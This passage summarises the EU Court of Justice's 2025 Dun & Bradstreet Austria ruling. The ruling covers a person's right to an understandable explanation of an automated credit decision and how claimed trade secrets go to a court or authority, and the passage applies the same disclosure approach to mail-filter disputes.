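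In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered how much a company may withhold after a telephone company refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. People in her position are entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles applied to their data, and a formula alone is not enough. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling applies only to automated decisions covered by Article 22, but the confidential outside expert suggested earlier could likewise decide what to disclose in disputes over a mail filter.
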